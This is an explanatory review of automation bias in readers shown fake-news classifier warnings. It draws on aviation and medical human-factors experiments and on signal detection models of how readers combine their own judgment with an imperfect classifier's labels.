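# Automation bias and classifier warnings on news: what happens to readers' judgments when the classifier is wrong

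## What are classifier warnings, and how is their effect on readers measured?

Classifier warnings are labels that appear beside a news story when software called a classifier rates the story as likely false. Professional fact-checkers cannot keep pace with the production of false news, and a classifier can check far more stories than they can. But it also makes mistakes, putting warnings on some true stories and leaving some false ones unlabeled. Readers who trust it then repeat its mistakes in addition to making their own. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, found the same problem among people flying aircraft with automated aids, and they call it automation bias.

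Experiments can test how much harm a classifier's mistakes do and whether readers still benefit from its warnings overall, but the answer can depend on the measure. If researchers count only the false stories people believe, a warning that makes people doubt all news, including true stories, will look like a success.

### From a story to a label

Classifiers use different inputs. *Trust It or Not* (Seo, Xiong and Lee, 2019) describes some that use only the text, for example by counting assertive words, which trusted sources use more, or by checking whether the topic sentence fits the main text. Others also use the pictures, the publisher, the accounts that posted the story, the comments under it, or the pattern in which it spread through a network. By the time a story has a pattern of spread, though, many people have already read it.

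Spezzano, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *That's Fake News!*, built a small, simple classifier. They took 384 articles, half real and half fake according to fact-checkers, and turned each into numbers: counts of word types and punctuation marks, readability scores, the amount of blur in the picture, the emotions on the faces in it, and the publisher's place on a scale from extreme left to extreme right. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the article is fake. The classifier was right 71% of the time with only an excerpt of the text, 78% when the title and picture were added, and 83% when the publisher's political bias was added too. Given the same three sets of information, 175 undergraduates who judged a sample of the articles were right 53%, 62% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

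None of those inputs involves checking a claim. The classifier had learned what fake articles tend to look like, and its mistakes followed from that. It called some real articles fake because their titles had unusually few dashes, parentheses and negations for real news. It called some fake articles real whose titles had few exclamation marks and few words about death, sex or religion. The classifier also misjudged 37.5% of the articles that gave the students trouble when they saw title and picture. Spezzano and colleagues see an opportunity, since the software could correct readers on the rest. But its overall error rate with the same inputs was only 22%, which suggests that it was less accurate on the articles where readers most needed help. The students judged only 32 articles, too few to settle the point.

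A warning appears when the classifier's estimated probability that a story is false exceeds a cut-off. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, note that the system designer typically chooses the cut-off for automated alarms. Lowering the cut-off catches more false stories but also puts warnings on more true ones, and raising it does the reverse. Neither change makes the classifier better at telling true stories from false ones.

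Someone also has to choose the warning's wording. Seo and colleagues showed people Facebook-style posts with the line "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm" underneath, and one version added an accuracy figure of 97%. The researchers attached the labels themselves, without running an algorithm, to stories that fact-checkers had already found false, so readers never saw a wrong warning. A label like this also leaves out the probability the classifier gave the story. With a cut-off of 0.5, a story that scores 0.51 gets the same words as one that scores 0.99.

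Most correction systems now in use mark only suspect stories. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) describes a similar pattern even where people do the checking. On X's Community Notes, users write notes on posts, and other users' ratings determine which notes appear. A contributor may write that a post is not misleading, but the rules never allow that note to appear under the post. Professional fact-checkers also confirm relatively few claims. Wack and Warren cite figures showing that True or Mostly True verdicts make up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's.

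A two-sided system labels true stories as well as false ones. Grok, the AI assistant on X, works this way when users ask it whether a post is true. Of 19,042 such posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it labeled 51.4% as true.

The two designs differ most in what an unlabeled story means. In a one-sided system, it may have passed the check or may never have been checked, and the reader cannot tell which. Wack and Warren found that 84.4% of the 29,294 posts that someone had doubted enough to ask Grok about had no Community Note, displayed or not, so the absence of a note on those posts was not a sign of approval.

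### The four cases

A story is either false or true, and the classifier is either right or wrong about it. The terms in parentheses come from alarm research.

| Story | Classifier | Case | One-sided system shows | Two-sided system shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Right | Correct warning (hit) | Warning | "False" |
| False | Wrong | Missed falsehood (miss) | Nothing | "True" |
| True | Wrong | Wrong warning (false alarm) | Warning | "False" |
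| True | Right | Correct pass (correct rejection) | Nothing | "True" |

Classifier accuracy is the share of stories that fall in the first and last rows. An accuracy of 80% doesn't show how many of the other 20% are missed falsehoods and how many are wrong warnings, and these two mistakes have opposite effects on readers.

### Automation bias, compliance and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks and written scenarios. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction or warning without checking other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. According to the review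 *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), automation bias produces both kinds of error when decision aids are imperfect.

A reader makes an error of commission by disbelieving a true story because of a wrong warning, and an error of omission by believing a false story because it had no warning. The distinction is less clear when the classifier labels stories either "true" or "false", because it then labels a false story it misses "true", and a reader who believes that story is following a wrong label, as in an error of commission.

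Researchers cannot detect either error from a single answer. People disbelieve true stories and believe false ones even without a classifier, so someone who rejects a true story with a wrong warning might have rejected it anyway. To measure the warning's effect, an experiment needs a comparison group that judges the same stories without warnings.

Two habits underlie the errors, and they help or harm depending on the classifier. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, named them compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on a warning. Reliance, or more explicitly reliance on silence, means taking the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

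How much a sensible reader should comply with warnings depends on the share of warnings that are right, and how much to rely on the absence of a warning depends on the share of unmarked stories that are true. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler) uses the standard terms for these shares, positive and negative predictive value. Both vary with the base rate, the proportion of all stories that are false. Suppose a classifier judges 80% of false stories and 80% of true stories correctly, and 100 of 1,000 stories are false. It issues 80 correct warnings and 180 wrong ones, so only 31% of its warnings are right. It leaves 740 stories unmarked, 20 of them false, so 97% of unmarked stories are true. If half the stories were false, both figures would be 80%.

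### Sensitivity and criterion

Someone who calls most false stories false may be good at spotting them, or may call most stories false. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out signals from noise, distinguishes between these explanations. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argue for applying it to news.

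Signal detection theory assumes that every story leaves the reader with some impression of how false it seems. False stories seem more false on average, but impressions vary, so those of true and false stories form two overlapping bell curves, which are equally wide in the usual version of the theory. The reader calls a story false if the impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres.

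Both come from two proportions. If a false story counts as the signal, as it does for Seo and colleagues, the hit rate H is the share of false stories that the reader calls false, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of true stories that the reader calls false. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A reader with a d′ of 0 does no better than guessing. The value of c is negative for a reader who readily calls stories false and positive for one who is reluctant to. Batailler and colleagues treat real stories as the signal, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so anyone comparing papers has to check which convention each one uses.

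Suppose two people each judge 100 false and 100 true stories without labels. The wary one calls 80 of the false stories false, but also 40 of the true ones. The trusting one calls 60 of the false stories false and only 20 of the true ones. Each gets 140 of the 200 right, an accuracy of 70%. Their d′ is also equal, at 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 for the wary reader and 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 for the trusting one, so they are equally good at telling false stories from true ones. Their criteria are −0.29 and +0.29, which means the wary reader leans toward answering "false" as much as the trusting reader leans toward answering "true".

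Researchers can also use the criterion to measure how people respond to warnings. Wiczorek and colleagues define compliance as the reader's unaided c minus the c for stories with a warning, and reliance as the c for stories without a warning minus the unaided c. A reader with a c of 0 unaided, −0.6 for stories with a warning and +0.2 for stories without one shows compliance of 0.6 and reliance of 0.2. A reader who ignores the aid scores zero on both. The contingent-criterion model, a standard account of how people use imperfect aids, also assumes that the threshold shifts with the cue.

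### Why belief in false stories is not enough

Many studies of misinformation report only how much people believe false items. On that measure, the wary reader, who believes 20 of 100 false stories, looks twice as good as the trusting reader, who believes 40. Yet the two are equally good at telling true from false, because the wary reader also believes only 60 of 100 true stories, while the trusting reader believes 80. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) object that this measure would count an intervention as effective even if it lowered belief in everything by the same amount. They add that true news is far more common than false news on social media, so general doubt falls mostly on true stories. If half the stories are false, both readers judge 70% correctly, but if only one in ten is false, the wary reader judges 62%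 correctly and the trusting reader 78%.

Guay and colleagues recommend discernment as the main outcome, which is the average rating of true stories minus the average rating of false ones. They also recommend then looking at the two averages separately to see which changed. Simple subtraction gives equal weight to the benefit of believing a true story and the harm of believing a false one. They accept other weightings if researchers state them before the experiment.

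Discernment is not the same thing as d′, as a third reader makes plain, one who will hardly call anything false.

| Reader | False stories called false | True stories called false | Accuracy | Discernment (points) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 80% | 40% | 70% | 40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Trusting | 60% | 20% | 70% | 40 | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| Very reluctant | 41% | 1% | 70% | 40 | 2.10 | +1.28 |

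All three readers have the same discernment, and so the same accuracy, because discernment is accuracy on another scale when answers are yes-or-no and there are equal numbers of true and false stories. But the very reluctant reader has almost twice the sensitivity of the others and loses most of the benefit because of where their threshold is. With a threshold at the midpoint, the same reader would be about 85% accurate.

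Rating scales make the problem worse. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled readers who rate stories from 1 to 7. They kept the bell curves for true and false stories exactly one standard deviation apart and changed only how readers used the scale. The difference between the average ratings of true and false stories was 0.997 when readers used the whole scale, 1.184 when they demanded more evidence before giving high ratings, and 2.180 when they answered mostly with 1s and 7s. So a warning that only made readers' ratings more extreme could appear to improve their ability to tell true stories from false ones. Higham and colleagues prefer the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is roughly the chance that a random true story gets a higher rating than a random false one. It varied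 by only 0.019 across the three cases.

When a reader sees a label, d′ describes the performance of the reader and label together. It can rise because the label carries information, even if the reader's own skill has not changed.

### How well people judge news unaided

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the 303 comparisons, and the average gap was 1.12 standard deviations. The objection of Higham and colleagues applies to this figure because it is a standardised difference between average ratings (Cohen's d), not a d′. The main results also held with d′ and c in the studies for which Pfänder and Altay had individual ratings, but these were only some of the total.

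They also compared the two kinds of error, and found people worse at recognising true news than false news. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raw average ratings were 0.60 for true stories and 0.36 for false ones, so true news was rated 0.40 below the ideal score of 1 and false news 0.36 above the ideal score of 0. The pooled difference between the errors was small, at 0.32 standard deviations. In the studies with individual data, 59% of participants leaned towards doubt and 35% towards belief. Politics affected which way people leaned but had no clear effect on discernment. People were biased towards doubting stories that went against their own side, but not stories that suited it.

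The average participant in these experiments already doubted true news somewhat too much, and a mistaken warning on a true story increases that doubt. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news, but a system that only issues warnings has no label for raising belief in true news.

The conclusion depends, though, on which stories researchers pick. Nearly all the studies used false stories that fact-checking sites had already debunked. Three papers, all from the United States, collected headlines as news outlets published them and had people judge them shortly afterwards. Their participants were worse at telling true from false, and they erred towards believing too much. A classifier is most useful on new stories that no fact-checker has reached yet, so these three papers may be a better guide than the other 64 to how its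 readers judge news.

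## What does human-factors research show about people who use imperfect aids?

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s, computers in airline cockpits calculated routes, monitored for faults and gave pilots instructions for handling them. The industry had adopted these computers partly to reduce human error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of such aircraft in simulated flights for omission and commission errors.

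In one set of simulated flights, the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly every pilot shut down the engine anyway, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

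The researchers still needed a comparison group without a computer.

### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flight task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching for 100 events, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

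The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. Skitka's report to NASA gives the average number of correct responses in each group:

| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed a real event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

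The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid therefore caused most of these omission errors. Commission errors were even more frequent. Students followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, even though a gauge or the map contradicted every one, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid "out-performed" those with it, but this is true only of the events the aid missed. The aid raised correct responses by 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered them by 52 points when it was wrong, so each failure cancelled the benefit of about four successes. The aid was right on 88% of events. If the students had behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, their advantage would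 have disappeared at about 80%. This is only a rough guide, because people depend less on an aid that fails more often.

In a second experiment with the same task, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students. Working with a partner, being instructed to verify everything, and seeing the word "Verify" beside each message made no difference to either kind of error. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

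### Wrong advice in medicine

Doctors who use imperfect aids show a similar mixture of benefit and harm. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in MRI images of knees. Their accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or less than 2% of all judgments, to automation bias.

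That result depends on how often the AI was right. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists significantly less accurate at reading mammograms whatever their experience, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, however, had earlier found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

### Why people follow a wrong cue

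According to Aviation Today, Skitka and her co-workers proposed several causes of automation bias. One is that accepting a computer's message takes less effort than checking it. People also tend to work less hard in a group than alone, and they may treat a computer as another member of the team. Finally, they may defer to it as an authority that knows more than they do.

The flight experiment offers some support for shared responsibility as an explanation. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Students who believed the aid made them more accurate also followed more wrong instructions (0.59), and the aid did make the group more accurate overall. Exaggerated trust seems a poor explanation, because the students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right when 94%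 were. They still followed most of the wrong ones.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, put more weight on attention. When several tasks compete, people look less often at the information behind a task that a machine is handling, so they can miss a gauge reading that contradicts the aid. They call this complacency. It occurs in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. One result of the flight experiment fits this account badly. Students with the aid were no better at keeping the marker on its target, so they gained little from whatever attention they saved on the gauges.

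*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people never consult the evidence against an aid, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the aid anyway. Inattention cannot explain the strong form, since these people have already seen the evidence.

Automated cues can also sway people who have only one task and all the evidence in front of them. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, asked 150 people to judge, with no time limit, whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Beside each pair, most participants saw a verdict that supposedly came from an algorithm but that the researchers had assigned at random. When the photographs showed two different people, participants wrongly judged them to be the same person 16% of the time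 with the label "different people" and 21% of the time with the label "same person". The label had a much stronger effect when a mask drawn over the lower half of one face left people less to see, with error rates of 13% and 33%. In a second experiment, stating the algorithm's accuracy reduced the extra influence that the label had on masked faces.

### Ignoring a good aid

People also reject advice that is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting or discarding it "disuse." *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) also describes a later definition that compares the aid's accuracy with the user's. Under that definition, misuse is trusting an aid that is less accurate than its user, and disuse is distrusting one that is more accurate.

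Disuse can waste most of an aid's value. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgments with an aid whose sensitivity was 3, enough to be right about 93% of the time with a neutral criterion. The aid also displayed a level of certainty for each judgment. Participants using it performed close to the least efficient strategies the researchers compared them with. Pairs of people working together combined their judgments much more efficiently than participants combined theirs with the aid's.

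People learn from experience with an aid, but slowly. Schuler describes experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people identified ships with the help of an aid. Participants used the aid too little at first and were slow to adjust. In one experiment the aid's accuracy changed partway through, and participants' use of it fell more after it got worse than it rose after it got better.

These results seem to conflict with the behaviour of the students who followed most of the wrong instructions, but both can happen if people adjust too little how much they rely on an aid. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe summarise earlier research as finding that an aid more accurate than its user improves the result, but by less than if the user had simply deferred to it. They add that when an aid's accuracy falls below about 75%, people may keep using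 it even if they would do better to ignore it.

### False alarms and misses

In theory, false alarms should teach people to doubt the alarm and comply with it less, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Misses should teach them to keep checking when the alarm is silent and rely less on its silence.

Dixon and colleagues tested whether the two effects are separate. They had 32 students track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure on half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, and some had a perfect one. The rest had an aid that was 60% accurate and made only one kind of mistake, and they knew from their instructions which kind to expect.

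| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) in detecting failures | Seconds to respond to a failure that set off a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 (comparable trials) |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Misses only | 8 of 40 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.37 |
| False alarms only | 40 of 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.69 |

Students whose aid missed some failures but gave no false alarms responded to its alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid. But they accepted its silence on only 5% of the failures it missed, and they did worse at tracking because they kept checking the gauge. Misses therefore reduced reliance on the aid's silence but not compliance with its alarms.

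False alarms reduced both. Students with this aid took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with a perfect aid, and accepted 35% of the false ones. Their tracking also got worse while the aid was silent, which suggests that they were checking the gauge then too, although they had no reason to because this aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss, and that it damages trust in the whole aid. These students were also worse at detecting failures than students with no aid.

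But each group had only about eight students, and an aid that raised a false alarm on 80% of the trials without a failure is an extreme case. Results differ with milder aids. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a collision warning that was about 75% accurate. One version made ten false alarms and ten misses, and another made 16 false alarms and four misses. The pilots judged collisions more accurately and flew better with the second version, despite its extra false alarms. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found no cry-wolf effect when false-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 15%. Their 60 students responded to about 97% of the alarms in every condition. The researchers think this was mainly because checking an alarm took a click and little effort.

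Being able to check also mattered in a series of experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), which Schuler describes. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which between 10% and 90% of the alarms were right. When most alarms were wrong and participants couldn't check them, they ignored a large number. They ignored far fewer when they could check, but ignored more again as their other task grew harder. Schuler's own meta-analysis found that, consistently across studies, people complied more without checking when more of the alarms were right, relied more on silence when silence was more often right, and checked more when the aid was worse.

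### The 70 percent figure

Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find the accuracy below which an aid is worse than no aid. They collected 35 comparisons between people with and without an aid, from studies in which people could see the raw information and knew that the aid was imperfect. Each comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of accuracy. They then fitted a straight line relating the score to the aid's accuracy. The line crossed zero at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Accuracy explained 41% of the variation in the scores.

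Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They objected to scoring by statistical significance, which depends partly on how many people took part, and used the size of each difference instead. They also dropped seven studies, some of which had no suitable comparison group, and added three, leaving 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

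Their fitted line put zero benefit at 65% accuracy, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Accuracy explained only 24% of the variation in benefit, and 13% after they removed two extreme results. They found no dependable link between an aid's benefit and its hit rate, its false-alarm rate or the share of its alarms that were right. The link with the false-alarm rate changed direction when they left out four influential results.

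The crossing point also depends on very few studies. Only two of the twelve studies showed any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar simulated flying tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten would give no crossing point.

Both of those studies measured performance on a secondary task. In all 19 comparisons where people had only one task, they did better with the aid, though the improvement was not always statistically significant. The least accurate of these aids was right 67% of the time. The 70% figure may therefore be a limit on useful aids only when busy people monitor something on the side.

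The cut-off can't be assumed to apply to news. The single-task studies covered visual searches, driving, baggage screening, identifying combat targets and predicting aircraft conflicts, and none involved judging whether a claim was true. A single cut-off also ignores how accurate people are without the aid, which mathematical models of aided detection take into account.

### From gauges to news

Labels swayed the people who compared faces even though they had no second task, such as holding a joystick steady. News readers usually have no second task either, so undivided attention may not protect them from automation bias. The labels swayed people most when they had little evidence of their own, and a headline on an unfamiliar subject gives a reader little evidence. Wrong warnings should therefore do the most harm on true stories about which the reader knows nothing, and less on stories the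 reader can judge independently.

A classifier's misses may do less damage in news than the aid's misses did in the flight simulator. Students without an aid caught 97% of the events that the aid missed, so students who had the aid and stopped watching could do much worse. The undergraduates whom Spezzano and colleagues tested on news articles were right at most 62% of the time without help. People who already miss many false stories lose less accuracy when a classifier makes them less watchful, and can gain more when it is right.

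But checking is harder for readers than it was for the students, who could glance at a gauge that was always correct. A reader has to search for other reports and decide which to believe. Manzey's results suggest that people who can't easily check will ignore warnings if most of them are wrong. Even a fairly good classifier could give mostly wrong warnings, because false stories are a small share of the news. Wickens and Colcombe describe the same problem in air traffic control, where conflicts are so rare that more than half of the alarms in some systems may be false.

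The students in Dixon's experiment saw the screen flash green or red after every trial to show whether they had answered correctly. A reader who disbelieves a true story because of a warning, however, may never find out that the story was true. Even people who check every answer are slow to notice that an aid has become worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid and reported when they thought its accuracy had dropped. After 20 screens, most had not reported even a drop of ten percentage points. After 100 screens, an aid that had started at 90% accuracy had to lose 4.6 points before half the participants would be expected to report it. For an aid that had started at 75%, the loss was only 2.5 points, but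 people were also readier to report a drop that had not happened. Readers, who rarely learn the right answer, would probably take longer to notice that a classifier had got worse.

News readers, unlike the students watching gauges, have their own opinions to compare with the label. A reader who is already sure that a story is true will probably take a warning on it for a false alarm, even if the warning is correct. Readers might therefore lose trust in the classifier after correct warnings on false stories they want to believe, but keep trusting it after wrong warnings on true stories they have no opinion about.

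## What does signal detection theory predict for a reader with an imperfect aid?

Robinson and Sorkin (1985), in *A contingent criterion model of computer assisted detection*, used signal detection theory to work out how an aid's benefit depends on its accuracy and its user's skill. Their model gives the best result a person and an aid can reach together, and researchers have since compared it with what people actually do.

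In the model, the aid gives its verdict first. The person then judges the same case, using one criterion if the aid reported a signal and another if it didn't. For news, the aid is a classifier and a signal is a false story. The examples below assume that the classifier labels every story "false" or "true".

### Deriving the ideal criterion

A reader has two pieces of evidence about a story: their own impression and the classifier's verdict. Each changes the odds that the story is false.

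If the reader's impression is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, false stories centre on +d′/2 and true stories on −d′/2. At an impression x, the curve for false stories is e^(d′x) times as high as the curve for true ones, so the impression multiplies the odds that the story is false by that factor. For a reader with a d′ of 0.53, an impression one standard deviation above the midpoint multiplies the odds by only 1.7.

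The verdict works the same way, by Bayes' rule:

odds after the verdict = odds before it × (share of false stories that get this verdict ÷ share of true stories that get it)

The ideal reader multiplies the two factors and calls the story false if the result is better than even. In logarithms, that means calling it false when ln(odds after the verdict) + d′x is above zero. The criterion is the value of x at which the sum is exactly zero:

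c* = −ln(odds after the verdict) / d′

A "false" verdict lowers the reader's criterion for calling the story false, and a "true" verdict raises it. The shift is larger when the aid is more accurate. It is also larger when the reader is less skilled, because a less skilled reader's impression is weaker evidence and must be more extreme to outweigh the verdict.

The last step is to add up the results over both verdicts. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology paper, gives the formulas. Write c(F) for the criterion after a "false" verdict, c(T) for the one after a "true" verdict, and Φ for the function that turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion:

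H = H(aid) × Φ(d′/2 − c(F)) + [1 − H(aid)] × Φ(d′/2 − c(T))

FA = FA(aid) × Φ(−d′/2 − c(F)) + [1 − FA(aid)] × Φ(−d′/2 − c(T))

These formulas assume that the aid's errors are independent of the reader's and that the aid's verdict doesn't change the reader's own d′. An early experiment by Kinchla, Townsend and colleagues, *Influence of Correlated Visual Cues on Auditory Signal Detection*, supported the second assumption. Lights that partly predicted a faint sound changed how readily people reported it but not how well they could hear it. But Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, mention two exceptions. Papastavrou and Lehto found signs that people's sensitivity differed with and without an alert, perhaps because an alert made them look more carefully. An experiment by Ingleby suggested a form of automation bias that the model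 leaves out. People with a highly accurate cue seemed to pay less attention to the sound, although the sound was still the better guide.

An aid's alerts and its silence may deserve different weights. Meyer and Kuchar work through an example in which a person with a d′ of 1 uses an aid that also has a d′ of 1 and gives alerts readily. An alert should move the person's criterion by 0.63 standard deviations, and silence should move it by 1.01 in the opposite direction. The alerts are weaker evidence than the silence because the aid gives them for about 79% of signals but also for about 42% of cases without a signal. The base rate also shifts both criteria, because it sets the odds of a signal before the aid gives its verdict.

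### A reader who is right 60% of the time

Suppose half the stories are false, the classifier correctly labels 70% of the false stories and 70% of the true ones, and the reader has a d′ of 0.53. With a neutral criterion, this reader is right 60% of the time without the classifier, about as often as the undergraduates who judged news articles for Spezzano and colleagues.

After a "false" verdict, the odds that the story is false are 7 to 3. The logarithm of 7/3 is 0.847, and dividing it by the reader's sensitivity, 0.53, gives an ideal shift of 1.60 standard deviations. A reader who makes this shift would call 96.9% of the false stories with this verdict false, and 90.9% of the true ones. Accuracy on these stories would be 0.7 × 96.9% + 0.3 × 9.1%, or 70.6%. By symmetry, it would be the same on stories with a "true" verdict.

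At best, the reader and classifier together are right 70.6% of the time. That is about ten percentage points better than the reader alone, but barely better than the classifier alone, which is right 70% of the time. Over 1,000 stories, the ideal reader overrules the classifier about 49 times, correctly in 27 cases and wrongly in 22.

The same reader disbelieves 91% of the true stories that carry a wrong warning, compared with 40% when judging alone. An experimenter who looked only at the classifier's mistakes would conclude that this reader has severe automation bias, even though the reader is using the classifier as well as anyone could. A reader with weak evidence can't avoid most of the classifier's mistakes without also rejecting many of its correct verdicts. The errors of the students in the flight simulator can't be explained this way, because they knew that their gauges were always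 right.

### When a pair beats both its members

The result depends on the reader's skill. In this table, the classifier is still right 70% of the time on both kinds of story, and the reader and the classifier still err independently.

| Reader alone | Ideal shift (standard deviations) | Best joint accuracy | Gain over the better of the two (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3.37 | 70.0% | 0.0 |
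| 60% | 1.60 | 70.6% | 0.6 |
| 65% | 1.10 | 72.3% | 2.3 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 75.3% | 5.3 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 78.8% | 3.8 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 82.7% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 91.1% | 1.1 |

The pair clearly beats both members only when they are about equally good. But the lower rows also show a reader gaining from a less accurate classifier. It may seem odd that someone who is right 80% of the time should listen to software that is right 70% of the time.

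A classifier that is right 70% of the time can help a reader who is right 80% of the time because readers are surer about some stories than others. For this reader, about 28% of stories leave an impression within half a standard deviation of the midpoint. The reader alone is right about only 60% of those doubtful stories, so the classifier's 70% is an improvement. On the rest, the reader's own impression is more reliable, and the ideal reader sticks to it. This works only if people can tell which of their own judgments are unreliable. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) shows that a user who cannot recognise when the aid, or their own unaided judgment, is likely to be wrong would do better to always accept the aid's advice or always ignore it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a related skill, telling right advice from wrong.

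Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best joint sensitivity for many combinations of user and aid, this time also choosing the best cut-off for the aid. They then fitted a formula to the results:

d′(pair) ≈ √[d′(user)² + d′(aid)² − 0.3 × d′(user) × d′(aid)]

The formula gives a combined d′ of 1.30 when the user and the aid each have a d′ of 1. For the 60% reader and the 70% classifier, it gives 1.10, compared with 1.08 from the full calculation. It is usually off by only a few hundredths, but it fails when one member of the pair is much weaker than the other. If the aid's d′ is less than 0.3 times the user's, the formula gives the pair a lower d′ than the user alone, which is impossible for an ideal user.

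The last term under the root accounts for the information lost when an aid gives only a yes-or-no verdict, as a classifier does when it shows only a label. If the aid passed on the full strength of its evidence and the user weighed it perfectly, the term would disappear, and two members with a d′ of 1 each would reach a combined d′ of 1.41. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows in a model that a less accurate aid can help the user more than a more accurate one if its stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

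All of this describes users who move their criterion by the right amount. Meyer and Kuchar also varied the size of the move. A user who moves too little performs close to their own unaided level, and one who moves too much performs close to the aid's. Which mistake is worse depends on whether the reader or the classifier is more accurate. If the 60% reader moves half as far as they should, joint accuracy falls to 68.8%, below the classifier alone. Moving too far lowers this reader's joint accuracy almost not at all. For the 80% reader, moving too far is the greater risk. Half the ideal move still gives 82.1%, but three times the ideal move gives 76.9%, which is worse than having no classifier. If the reader and the classifier are each right 70% of the time, neither mistake can take joint accuracy below 70%.

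### Errors on the same stories

The calculations so far are optimistic because they assume that the reader and the classifier make errors independently. A well-written false story may fool both the reader and a classifier that relies on writing style. Agreement between them is then weaker evidence, and the reader is less able to correct the classifier where it fails.

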